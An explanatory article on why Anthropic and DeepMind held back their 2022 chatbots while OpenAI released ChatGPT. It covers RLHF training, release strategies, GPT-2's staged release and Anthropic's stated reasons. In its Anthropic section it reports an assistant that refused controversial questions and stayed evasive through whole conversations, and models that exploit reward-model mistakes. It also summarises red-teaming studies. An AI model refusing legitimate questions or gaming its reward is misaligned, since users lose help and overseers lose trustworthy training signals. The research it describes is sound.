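# Why Anthropic and DeepMind held back their chatbots in 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT

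## Chatbots in the laboratories of 2022 and the ways they could be released

By the autumn of 2022 several AI companies had built chatbots that could answer questions, hold a conversation and refuse some harmful requests, but most kept them from the public. Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, used an early version of its chatbot Claude internally. DeepMind, the London laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, described a chatbot called Sparrow in a paper that September but did not give the public access to it. OpenAI, also in San Francisco, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", free to anyone who registered. Rival chatbots followed within months, and people have since argued about whether the earlier caution delayed the race to release chatbots, made no difference to it or helped start it.

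A dialogue prototype is a working chatbot that a laboratory builds for research and lets only its staff or selected testers use. Sparrow and early Claude were dialogue prototypes, whereas ChatGPT was a public service from its first day online.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions on a large amount of text. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages, according to the company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Its 2020 successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters.

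Such a model has no particular tendency to help its user. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributed this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next word on a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. Its remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

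The work had three steps. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. A reward model gives every answer a score $r$, and the usual formula connects scores to human choices like this:

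$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead for A means people should choose it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. No one had to grade these answers, which is a large part of why the method is affordable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model trained on the score alone tends to find and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

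The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger. On tasks where the answer should have used only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but scored about the same on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the "human feedback" reflected the preferences of a few dozen contractors and of the researchers who instructed them.

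OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data that had gone into the original model. A laboratory that already had a large language model could therefore turn it into an assistant with relatively little additional computing power and data. The post also says that a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful instructions better, unless its developer trains it to refuse them.

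Red-teaming is the search for such failures before ordinary users run into them. Testers try to make the model behave badly, for example by coaxing it into abuse or dangerous advice, and the developer uses the successful attempts to retrain the model or build filters. Some testers may come from outside the developer. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes giving expert red-teamers and independent auditors access before the public. Red-teaming finds only the faults that somebody thinks to test for, and a few dozen testers can find faults without showing how the model will behave with a million users.

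### Release options in order of openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places AI systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 on a scale from fully closed to fully open. More openness makes outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control. In order of increasing openness, the practical choices for a company with a finished chatbot in 2022 were internal use, access for outside researchers, a private beta, paid access for developers and a free public website.

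With internal use, only employees talk to the model. They can study it as closely as they like, and the company risks little beyond a leak. But the testers all work for the company and know roughly how the system works, so the company learns little about what outsiders would ask. Outsiders have to trust the company's results, and Solaiman points out that a developer can choose flattering samples for the announcement.

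Outside researchers may have skills the company lacks, and they may publish what they find, which is both a benefit and a risk to the company. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, warned that auditors who depend on a company for access may worry about losing it if they share unflattering results. It suggested that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

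A private beta is a trial open only to invited users. It shows how people use a model when studying it is not their job. The company can withdraw invitations, and because the model stays on its own servers, it can also update the model or shut it down with little disruption. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives this as a reason to start small. However, secrecy is harder to maintain, because invited users share screens and passwords and the company cannot fully monitor this.

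Developers usually pay for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the company's computers and get the model's reply back. The company learns which uses people will pay for, and it can log activity, cap the number of requests and cut off a customer. It also takes on some responsibility for how the model behaves inside other firms' products, whose users it has no direct contact with. Outsiders can also use the API to learn things the company has kept to itself. Solaiman gives the example of GPT-3, whose various model sizes people worked out by running a set of tests through OpenAI's API.

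A free public website requires no programming and no contract, so it attracts the largest and most varied group of users, including people who attack the model for fun. Developers learn more from this option than from any other about how a chatbot fails in ordinary use. Solaiman placed ChatGPT in this category and noted that an easy conversational format lets a wider range of people examine a model but raises concern about misuse. The company pays for the computing behind every answer, and the public and competitors can see any embarrassing reply immediately. The company can still change the model overnight or close the site, but it loses that control if it lets people download the model's weights (the trained parameters), because nobody can recall a copied file.

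A developer can also use several of these options in turn. In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, to wider groups or in larger versions, with time between steps to observe the effects. OpenAI argues for a related approach, iterative deployment, on the grounds that developers and society learn how to handle AI systems from early and frequent releases.

Each company chose among these options without direction from an outside body. Solaiman found no standards organisation that gave such direction, and as late as October 2026 *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) described the leading proposals for staged and controlled access as choices that each developer makes for its own product. In Solaiman's survey, Google and DeepMind accounted for the most closed systems, while OpenAI most often restricted access without closing it off completely. Her count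 leaves out models refined with RLHF, so it describes the companies' general practice and is not direct evidence about their chatbots.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's habit goes back to February 2019, when it kept AI work secret and cited safety as the reason. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) called this the first known case of a major research group doing so.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but expected two fairly modest gains from holding back: fewer organisations would publish such a model at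 first, and the field would have more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the seven people who signed the announcement.

In May 2019 OpenAI began releasing larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, starting with one of 355 million parameters, up from 124 million in February (it had first counted these as 345 and 117 million). It also gave the two larger versions to partners in AI and security research. It released the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November (Synced, 2019). At each stage OpenAI considered, among other things, how soon others would replicate the model. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. One independent researcher, Conor Leahy,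 announced that he would publish his copy against OpenAI's plan, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, according to a look back at the year by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

The delay did produce research. Partners at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged news articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged that rate too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had said that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. For example, if a detector errs on 5%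 of both human and machine texts, and one text in a hundred comes from a machine, roughly five out of every six texts it flags were written by people.

OpenAI reported when it released the full model that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not know of every threat and that determined groups could build such models themselves.

Many machine-learning researchers had objected from the first day. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summed up the mood among academics who work on language, who thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to hold it back except to attract the media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model but not the academics who could have tested its claims, and that it had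 published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a risk assessment. EFF also rejected OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security that refers to keeping a flaw quiet until the manufacturer has repaired it. Fake news has no manufacturer who could repair it, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in *The Gradient*, argued that secrecy helps against some dangers but not others. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but knowing about Photoshop does protect people from doctored photographs. Zhang considered GPT-2 more like Photoshop, so the best defence was to let everybody see what it could do. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, made a technical case for release in *Grover*. They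 built a fake news generator and found that the generator itself was the best detector of its output, with 92% accuracy, so defenders need the model too. Even so, they restricted the largest version to researchers for some months before publishing it.

OpenAI had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also in *The Gradient*, answered the Photoshop comparison by arguing that faking had never been so easy and that the public had never relied so much on social media for the truth. CSET recalled that reactions in policy circles were largely positive, even among people who thought this particular model was not especially risky.

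The lack of visible misuse does not settle the dispute, because it fits equally well with the view that staging worked and with Zhang's observation that GPT-2's text was too incoherent to be of much use to a propagandist. Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the episode in a 2024 essay, which Willison (2024) quoted at length in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark still thought that well-founded forecasts of AI risk eventually come true, but he judged that they had a poor record on timing, scale and severity. By 2024, a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train.

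In 2019, EFF warned that other private laboratories might take OpenAI's decision to limit the release of GPT-2 as permission to publish less, and that an arms race between large companies might replace open research. Solaiman's survey shows that language models did become more closed after GPT-2. This does not prove that OpenAI's example was the cause, because the models were also becoming more powerful, which Solaiman acknowledges called for more safeguards.

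### InstructGPT on sale

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its API and never offered the model for download. On 27 January 2022 it made InstructGPT the API's default. VentureBeat reported that this followed a trial with selected customers, which had begun in January 2021. OpenAI had trained the first trial version only on the contractors' written examples. It also trained the models that became the default on the human feedback data, using a method it described as slightly different from the one in its paper.

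Ten months before ChatGPT's release, a developer with an API account could already pay to use a model trained on human preferences and build a product on it. OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before they went live, filtered content and watched for misuse. It acknowledged that the models still invented facts and produced toxic, sexual and violent text. Chat made up only 8.4% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type.

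### Chatbots and related models, January 2020 to March 2023

| Date | System | Developer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | Google only |
| April 2020 | BlenderBot | Facebook (later Meta) | Anyone able to download and run it |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Invited developers, in a private beta of the API |
| January 2021 | InstructGPT, first version | OpenAI | Selected API customers |
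| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google | Google only |
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Developers in supported countries, with no waiting list |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT, as the API default | OpenAI | Developers with an API account |
| During 2022 | Early Claude | Anthropic | No public access |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Adults in the United States, on a free public website |
| August 2022 | LaMDA, in the AI Test Kitchen app | Google | People in the United States who registered, in small groups |
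| September 2022 | Sparrow | DeepMind | DeepMind and participants in its studies |
| November 2022 | Galactica, a model for scientific text | Meta | Anyone, on a free public website, for about three days |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Anyone in a supported country who registered, free |
| February 2023 | Bard | Google | Selected testers |
| February 2023 | Bing chat | Microsoft | People admitted from a waiting list |
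| 14 March 2023 | Claude, public launch | Anthropic | Businesses and developers who applied for access |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Paying ChatGPT subscribers, and developers from a waiting list |

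## Anthropic's early Claude: what existed in 2022 and who could use it

By April 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot with 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as the largest InstructGPT. It could answer questions, edit documents and talk through plans, and Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers described this assistant and its successors in three papers that year. They referred to the models by size and training method, so any link between one of these models and the first Claude is an inference.

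### How Anthropic trained the assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained them with RLHF, as OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, but skipped the first step of imitating human-written answers. It started instead from a model that already behaved a little like an assistant, because it had been trained to respond as if its input began with a long prompt of sample conversations.

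Crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelance site Upwork typed whatever requests they liked into a chat window. The model offered two replies at each turn, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from it. In separate red-teaming sessions, the workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

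Anthropic collected these comparisons in three rounds:

| Model the crowdworkers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, showing only its best replies (usually out of 16) as rated by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about once a week | 22,000 | None |

That makes about 162,000 comparisons, or roughly 40,000 conversations at the typical four comparisons each. For about five weeks, Anthropic gave the crowdworkers an updated model each week, and their choices helped train the next one. This gave Anthropic a small, paid version of the feedback a company gets from releasing a chatbot to the public.

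### How good it was

Anthropic hired professional writers to play the part of the assistant. Crowdworkers compared the writers' answers with the model's and preferred the model's about 57% of the time, a lead of less than 0.3 points by the reward-model formula given earlier. Bai, Jones and colleagues cautioned that the result might not carry over to real tasks and that the test had not been adversarial.

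The judges also did little fact-checking. They often preferred answers with broken web links, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The win over professional writers is decent evidence that the assistant wrote fluent answers that looked useful, but much weaker evidence that the answers were right.

RLHF made the smaller models worse at standard language tests. It improved the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the tests gave no worked examples, and left their scores unchanged when the tests gave some. Anthropic could therefore improve behaviour without losing ability at the size that mattered for a product.

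The researchers also looked for the point at which more training stopped helping. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained the assistant against one of the two and checked its answers with the other. The scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that they drifted apart, a sign that the assistant was learning the quirks of one reward model. For much of the training, the improvement followed a simple pattern:

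$$\text{gain in score} \propto \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Doubling the gain in score therefore takes about four times the divergence.

### Harmful requests and evasive answers

A model trained only to be helpful was far easier to provoke into harmful replies than one trained on comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues studied such attacks much more closely in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (September 2022). They had 324 crowdworkers in the United States make 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies out of models with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters. Larger models were harder to provoke only if they had been trained with RLHF.

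At every size, though, the model that was hardest to provoke into harmful replies was one without RLHF. It wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that a reward model rated least harmful, and it tended to stay harmless by dodging the question. About 50 workers made some 80% of the attacks, and Anthropic did not know what expertise they had, so a team of specialists might have found more ways to provoke the models. Ganguli and colleagues used the same models as the April paper, so their results are further evidence about that assistant's safety, not evidence that a newer one existed.

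*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that the RLHF assistant, too, often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests.

To remedy this, the researchers replaced human judgements about harm with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. They gave a helpful model harmful requests, such as for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it usually complied. They then prompted the model to criticise its reply against one of the principles and rewrite it, and repeated this several times with other principles. In the wifi example, the rewritten answer advised against hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and could be illegal. The researchers then trained a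 model to give the rewritten answers straight away.

In the next stage, this new model wrote pairs of replies to harmful requests, and a language model chose the better reply in each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant, which again had 52 billion parameters, to versions trained on human judgements of harm. However, Anthropic had told the crowdworkers to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The older versions had learned from people who rewarded evasion, so part of the improvement comes from a change in what Anthropic asked for.

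*Constitutional AI* came out on 15 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT. Anthropic must have done most of the work before ChatGPT appeared, since two weeks is very little time for such experiments, but the paper does not prove what the company had in the summer.

### What Anthropic published

Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons with the April paper and the red-team attacks with the September one. Bai, Jones and colleagues hoped releasing such data would become standard practice. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that developers had already deployed models trained to be safe with RLHF, and believed the red-team data would help others find the strengths and weaknesses of such models. In December Anthropic added prompts, principles and sample answers from its work on Constitutional AI.

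Another laboratory with its own large language model could copy much of the method from this material. Anthropic did not release the assistant to the public or publish its weights.

### Who used it before ChatGPT

The crowdworkers are the best-documented outside users. Anthropic paid them to talk to the assistant, on tasks it had set, months before ChatGPT existed. When Anthropic picked its regular workers for the April paper, about 20 people accounted for roughly 80% of the data.

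Anthropic's staff used Claude mainly for safety research, according to the company's March 2023 strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety*.

Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, reportedly recalled in 2025 that there was also a "friends and family" version in Slack. He doesn't mention it in his interview on Lenny's Podcast that July (Thompson's transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025), though he does recall starting Anthropic's product team from scratch and persuading the company that it needed a product instead of only doing research. A Slack version is plausible, because Anthropic's invited testers were using Claude in Slack that winter, but the reports of Mann's recollection are second-hand and don't establish when it began or how many people had it.

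Anthropic has also said that it had been giving selected researchers on safety and social impacts access to Claude "since 2022", before it sold the model commercially. It did not give a month, so some of these researchers may have had Claude well before ChatGPT, or access may have begun only in December, after ChatGPT came out.

### When Anthropic trained the first Claude

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. This is the best evidence available because it comes from the company itself, less than a year after the event. A June 2026 Reuters article, reprinted by Inside Retail, gives the date as "early 2022" but cites Anthropic, so it is probably a loose paraphrase of the same claim. Reports of Mann's recollections give March 2022, which fits both.

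In 2024, however, TIME magazine dated the first Claude to the summer of 2022, and some chronologies list August as the month training finished.

The dates could refer to different versions. Anthropic already had a language model with 52 billion parameters when it began the work for the April paper, and towards the end of that work it was producing a new assistant about once a week. The March date might refer to the first usable assistant, and the August date to the first finished model that Anthropic considered releasing. None of the accounts defines "first version" closely enough to confirm this.

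Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also used the name loosely. On a podcast with the investor Nikhil Kamath, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said that in 2022, before ChatGPT, the company had "an early version of Claude, Claude 1". That name usually refers to the model Anthropic launched in March 2023, but Anthropic could have kept training the model in the months before that launch.

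Anthropic could have held Claude back for about eight months before ChatGPT came out if the model was ready in March, but only about three if it was ready at the end of August. The date also affects how much outsiders can know about the model. If the first Claude was the assistant from the April paper or a close variant, Anthropic described its training and faults in detail at the time. If it was a later, stronger model, the April results show only what Anthropic had achieved by then.

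### Early comparisons with ChatGPT

In the winter after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic ran a closed beta of Claude in Slack. TechCrunch had not managed to get access, and its article *Anthropic's Claude improves on ChatGPT but still suffers from limitations* drew on what testers wrote on Twitter after an embargo on media coverage ended. TechCrunch concluded from these posts that Claude appeared better than ChatGPT in key ways but still had clear limitations.

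This is favourable evidence, but there isn't much of it. The testers were a small invited group, and posts about individual conversations are not a controlled test. They were also using the winter version of Claude, which Anthropic had had most of a year to improve since the spring. The posts make it likely that Anthropic had a serious rival to ChatGPT in development before November, because it could hardly have built one from nothing in a few weeks. It is much less certain that the spring version would have impressed the same people.

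Anthropic evidently thought its 2022 model was ahead of what the public could use. In March 2023 it explained that it had begun to deploy Claude because the model's lead over "the public state of the art" had narrowed. In the spring of 2022 the closest public equivalent was InstructGPT, but the April paper allows only a rough comparison. Bai, Jones and colleagues ran their assistant on prompts from the InstructGPT and LaMDA papers, generated 17 answers to each, and printed the one their reward model ranked in the middle, so that readers would not see only the best. Readers can compare these answers with OpenAI's and Google's, but the paper's human preference figures compare Anthropic's models only with one another and with the hired writers.

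Most people had to wait even longer to try Claude. Anthropic opened it to businesses and developers on 14 March 2023, but its chat interface was still in "private alpha" afterwards, with tens of thousands of people on a waiting list, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic quietly expands access to Claude private alpha at open source event*. Anthropic gave access to a select group of the more than 5,000 attendees at the event, a meetup in San Francisco.

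## Why Anthropic kept Claude internal: the reasons it gave from 2023 to 2026

On 8 March 2023, six days before it opened Claude to businesses, Anthropic published a short explanation of why it had not released the model the year before. ChatGPT had by then been public for more than three months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the decision again in interviews in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Anthropic and Amodei consistently said that the company had a chatbot before ChatGPT and chose to hold it back, but they gave different reasons. Only one of those reasons explains why Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

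### The explanation of March 2023

In two sentences of its long essay *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that after training the first Claude it had decided to put safety research ahead of public deployment. The sentences appear in a passage about capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Anthropic generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also wanted to be careful about demonstrating what the most advanced systems could do, even if it published nothing about how they worked, and it gave Claude as an example.

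From the start, Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping Claude internal. It wanted to use the model for research, and it did not want to speed up other developers. Demonstrating a model can speed them up even if it reveals no technical secrets. Once rivals know that something works, investing in it is less risky, and their investors may ask why they have nothing similar.

The research reason follows from Anthropic's argument for building large models. Anthropic expected some dangers to appear only in systems close to human ability, and believed that some safety methods, including Constitutional AI, worked only on large models. It also wanted to learn how safety methods change as models grow, and to have convincing evidence if large models turned out to be very dangerous. Anthropic needed its own powerful model for this research, but could do the work without letting the public use it.

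Anthropic acknowledged that safety researchers who build powerful models may hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. But if they are too cautious, they end up studying systems far behind the best ones, and their research slows down. Anthropic called this a balancing act and did not offer a rule for striking it.

Anthropic said it deployed Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available model had narrowed. On this reasoning, the harm of a release depends on how much it adds to what is already public. In the summer of 2022 the public had no chatbot like Claude, so a release would have shown rivals something new, but by March 2023 rivals had already seen most of it in ChatGPT.

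Anthropic did not explain how it measured the gap or how small it had to be. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on the day Claude launched, so Anthropic's launch did not advance the capabilities available to the public.

### Amodei's accounts from 2024 to 2026

*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, described a harder decision, in which Amodei worried so much about the consequences of releasing Claude that he chose to continue internal safety testing instead. He wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had been right, but that "it's not totally clear-cut". Perrigo found the uncertainty understandable, since a race began anyway.

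Most of that explanation is in the journalist's words. The profile quotes Amodei directly on his verdict on the decision and a comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. It is good evidence of how Anthropic in 2024 wanted people to understand the decision, but weaker evidence of what Amodei was thinking in 2022.

Amodei gave a fuller answer in early 2025, when Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, told him that a cynic would say Anthropic's mission was marketing and asked for specific examples to the contrary. In the council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, one of his examples is the first Claude. He says Anthropic delayed it by "roughly six months" because the technology was so new that the company was unsure of its safety properties, and because it was unsure that it wanted to be the one to start a race.

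Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, but Amodei's six months before the March 2023 launch go back only to September 2022. He may have been counting from when Claude was ready for release.

Ben Mann, the co-founder who started Anthropic's product team, reportedly recalled in 2025 that staff had debated a release and feared "too much acceleration". The report is second-hand, and the phrase does not appear in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, the transcript of his long interview that July, so the report adds little to what Amodei has said himself.

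Amodei gave his most explicit account in February 2026 on Nikhil Kamath's podcast. In The Singju Post's transcript, *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026), he said Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would start an arms race and "not give us enough time to build these systems safely". He called the situation "a one-time overhang", in which Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. After somebody else released one, he said, Anthropic concluded that the arms race had begun and felt free to release its own. NDTV quoted the same remarks in nearly identical words, so the wording is reliable even though the transcript comes from a third party.

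"Overhang" seems to mean the gap between what a few laboratories knew and what the public had seen. The first company to release a good chatbot would permanently close much of that gap.

As in 2025, Amodei was answering someone who doubted his sincerity. Kamath had just told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, and that Anthropic might do better to admit it wants profit. Amodei replied that people should judge the company by its actions, and cited the delay as an example. His account may still be true, but a chief executive defending his company's character has little reason to mention that it was also short of staff, or had not yet decided whether it wanted a product.

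### Whether the reasons are compatible

The four accounts emphasise different things:

| Account | Using Claude for research | Not speeding others up | Doubts about Claude's own safety | More time to make future systems safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Yes | Yes, by limiting demonstrations | Not given | Not given |
| Perrigo, 2024 | Internal safety testing | Yes, by avoiding a race | Implied by the testing | Not given |
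| Council on Foreign Relations, early 2025 | Not given | Yes, by avoiding a race | Yes | Not given |
| The Singju Post, February 2026 | Not given | Yes, by avoiding an arms race | Not given | Yes |

In 2025 Amodei's safety concern was that Claude might have faults Anthropic had not found. In 2026 it was that companies in a race would build later, more powerful systems too quickly. These concerns are separate, because a developer could be certain that its present chatbot was harmless and still fear a race, or doubt the chatbot's safety even without competitors.

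In 2022 all of these reasons supported keeping Claude internal, so Anthropic could have held them all at once. But they imply different conditions for ending the wait. A company worried about its model's faults should wait for good test results, whatever its rivals do, while one that wants to avoid starting a race can stop waiting as soon as somebody else starts one.

Anthropic's explanation in 2023 and Amodei's in 2026 both fit the second pattern. Neither mentions a test that Claude had passed. Anthropic had developed Constitutional AI in the meantime, but did not cite this safety progress as its reason for launching. The wish not to speed others up is also the only reason that appears in all four accounts, and it probably determined the timing.

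Research doesn't fully explain why Anthropic kept Claude internal, because a company can sell access to a model and study it at the same time, as Anthropic has done since 2023. Research and release compete only when a company is short of people or computing power, so this reason partly depends on how small Anthropic was.

In the same conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. If that is right, internal testing could never have shown that Claude was safe. Anthropic could still expect testing to find the worst faults, which would be enough to make a few months of it worthwhile. But Amodei's remark is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, and it gives no indication of when a cautious company should stop testing.

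In 2022 Anthropic also published its methods and much of its data while keeping its chatbot private, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to avoid speeding others up. Anthropic classed RLHF and Constitutional AI as "alignment capabilities" rather than capabilities research. It used the term for methods that make AI systems more helpful, honest and harmless.

Anthropic acknowledged that methods like RLHF are often commercially valuable and that people in AI safety disagree about whether RLHF was "really" safety research. Anthropic believes it was. The company's later safety methods built on RLHF, and it hoped developers would invest more in safety if the work also improved their products.

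There is a reasonable case for treating a paper and a chatbot differently, because a few thousand specialists read a paper, whereas a chatbot can impress investors, journalists and rival companies' managers within days. Still, a rival that had already decided to build a chatbot would have learned more from the papers than from the chatbot itself. Even in 2022, Anthropic's wish not to speed up other developers had limits, because it was willing to help them when it thought the safety benefit was large enough.

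### Evidence from before ChatGPT

Amodei told Kamath that the decision was public and well documented, but Anthropic has described it publicly only since March 2023. None of the four accounts quotes a memo, email or public statement from before 30 November 2022 that explains why Anthropic was not releasing Claude.

The research reason has the best support in evidence from 2022. Anthropic's papers from that April and September show its researchers using their assistant for the kind of safety work the company later described. Anthropic also knew from this work that the assistant had faults that could justify a delay, but the papers are not evidence that it delayed release because of them.

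The closest thing to early evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid a race is a later account of a conversation. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known among people who follow AI, said in 2024 that he had talked with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. As he remembered it, Anthropic planned to build models at or beyond the frontier (the most capable models in existence) for its safety research, but give outsiders only second-best models and let other companies move first. That way, it would stay relevant without adding to a race.

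That is very close to what Amodei said in 2026. But Gwern described the conversation more than a year after it took place. By then he had seen Anthropic wait for ChatGPT, which may have affected his memory.

Critics of Anthropic also quote an early description of its approach. Under this approach, the company should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art", but should not race ahead, build models far bigger than anyone else's or stir up excitement about the latest advances. The description broadly supports Gwern's recollection, though it does not mention a finished chatbot awaiting release.

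Together these make it likely that, before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic already wanted to avoid speeding others up, and did not invent the reason afterwards. Hindsight has probably made the sacrifice seem larger. Perrigo wrote that Amodei knew a release could bring Anthropic fame and fortune. Amodei may well have thought so, but in the summer of 2022 nobody had seen a chatbot gain users as fast as ChatGPT later did. He could have feared a race without knowing that he was giving up the lead in consumer AI, which is how he described the sacrifice in 2026.

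### Staff, products and money

Anthropic also had practical reasons to wait. Perrigo put its staff at roughly 50 in the summer of 2022. A public chatbot needs engineers to keep it online, people to handle abuse and complaints, and enough computing power to serve its users. OpenAI had been building this kind of operation around its API since 2020, whereas Anthropic was a research company that would have had to start from scratch.

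Mann recalled that he had to persuade his colleagues to have a product at all. If Anthropic had not yet agreed to sell anything when it finished training Claude, then it would have kept the model internal by default. This would make the decision less dramatic than it sounds in TIME. But Mann did not date the discussion, so it may have taken place before Claude was ready.

There are no public figures for how many users Anthropic could have served in 2022. Either a shortage of computing power or caution about letting too many people in at once would explain the long waiting list for its chat interface after the March 2023 launch.

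Anthropic probably did not lack money in the summer of 2022. It had completed a funding round that April, and Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency firm FTX invested $500 million in the company, according to Perrigo. Anthropic could therefore afford months of research without income from customers.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic could expect no more money from FTX, and investors were suddenly eager to see chatbots. This would have given Anthropic a commercial reason to launch in early 2023, in addition to the principled reason provided by the narrowing gap. Amodei has not linked the collapse to the launch, and the timing alone does not show that it influenced him.

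Mann has since argued, in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, that without revenue and widespread use, Anthropic would lack the money for future safety research and the influence it wants over policy. He also describes a later product that Anthropic held back, a prototype consumer application in which Claude operated the user's computer. The company could not make it safe enough and released only a sample version for developers.

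The example makes it more plausible that doubts about safety contributed to the delay in 2022, because Anthropic has evidently restricted a product over such doubts when it was no longer worried about starting a race.

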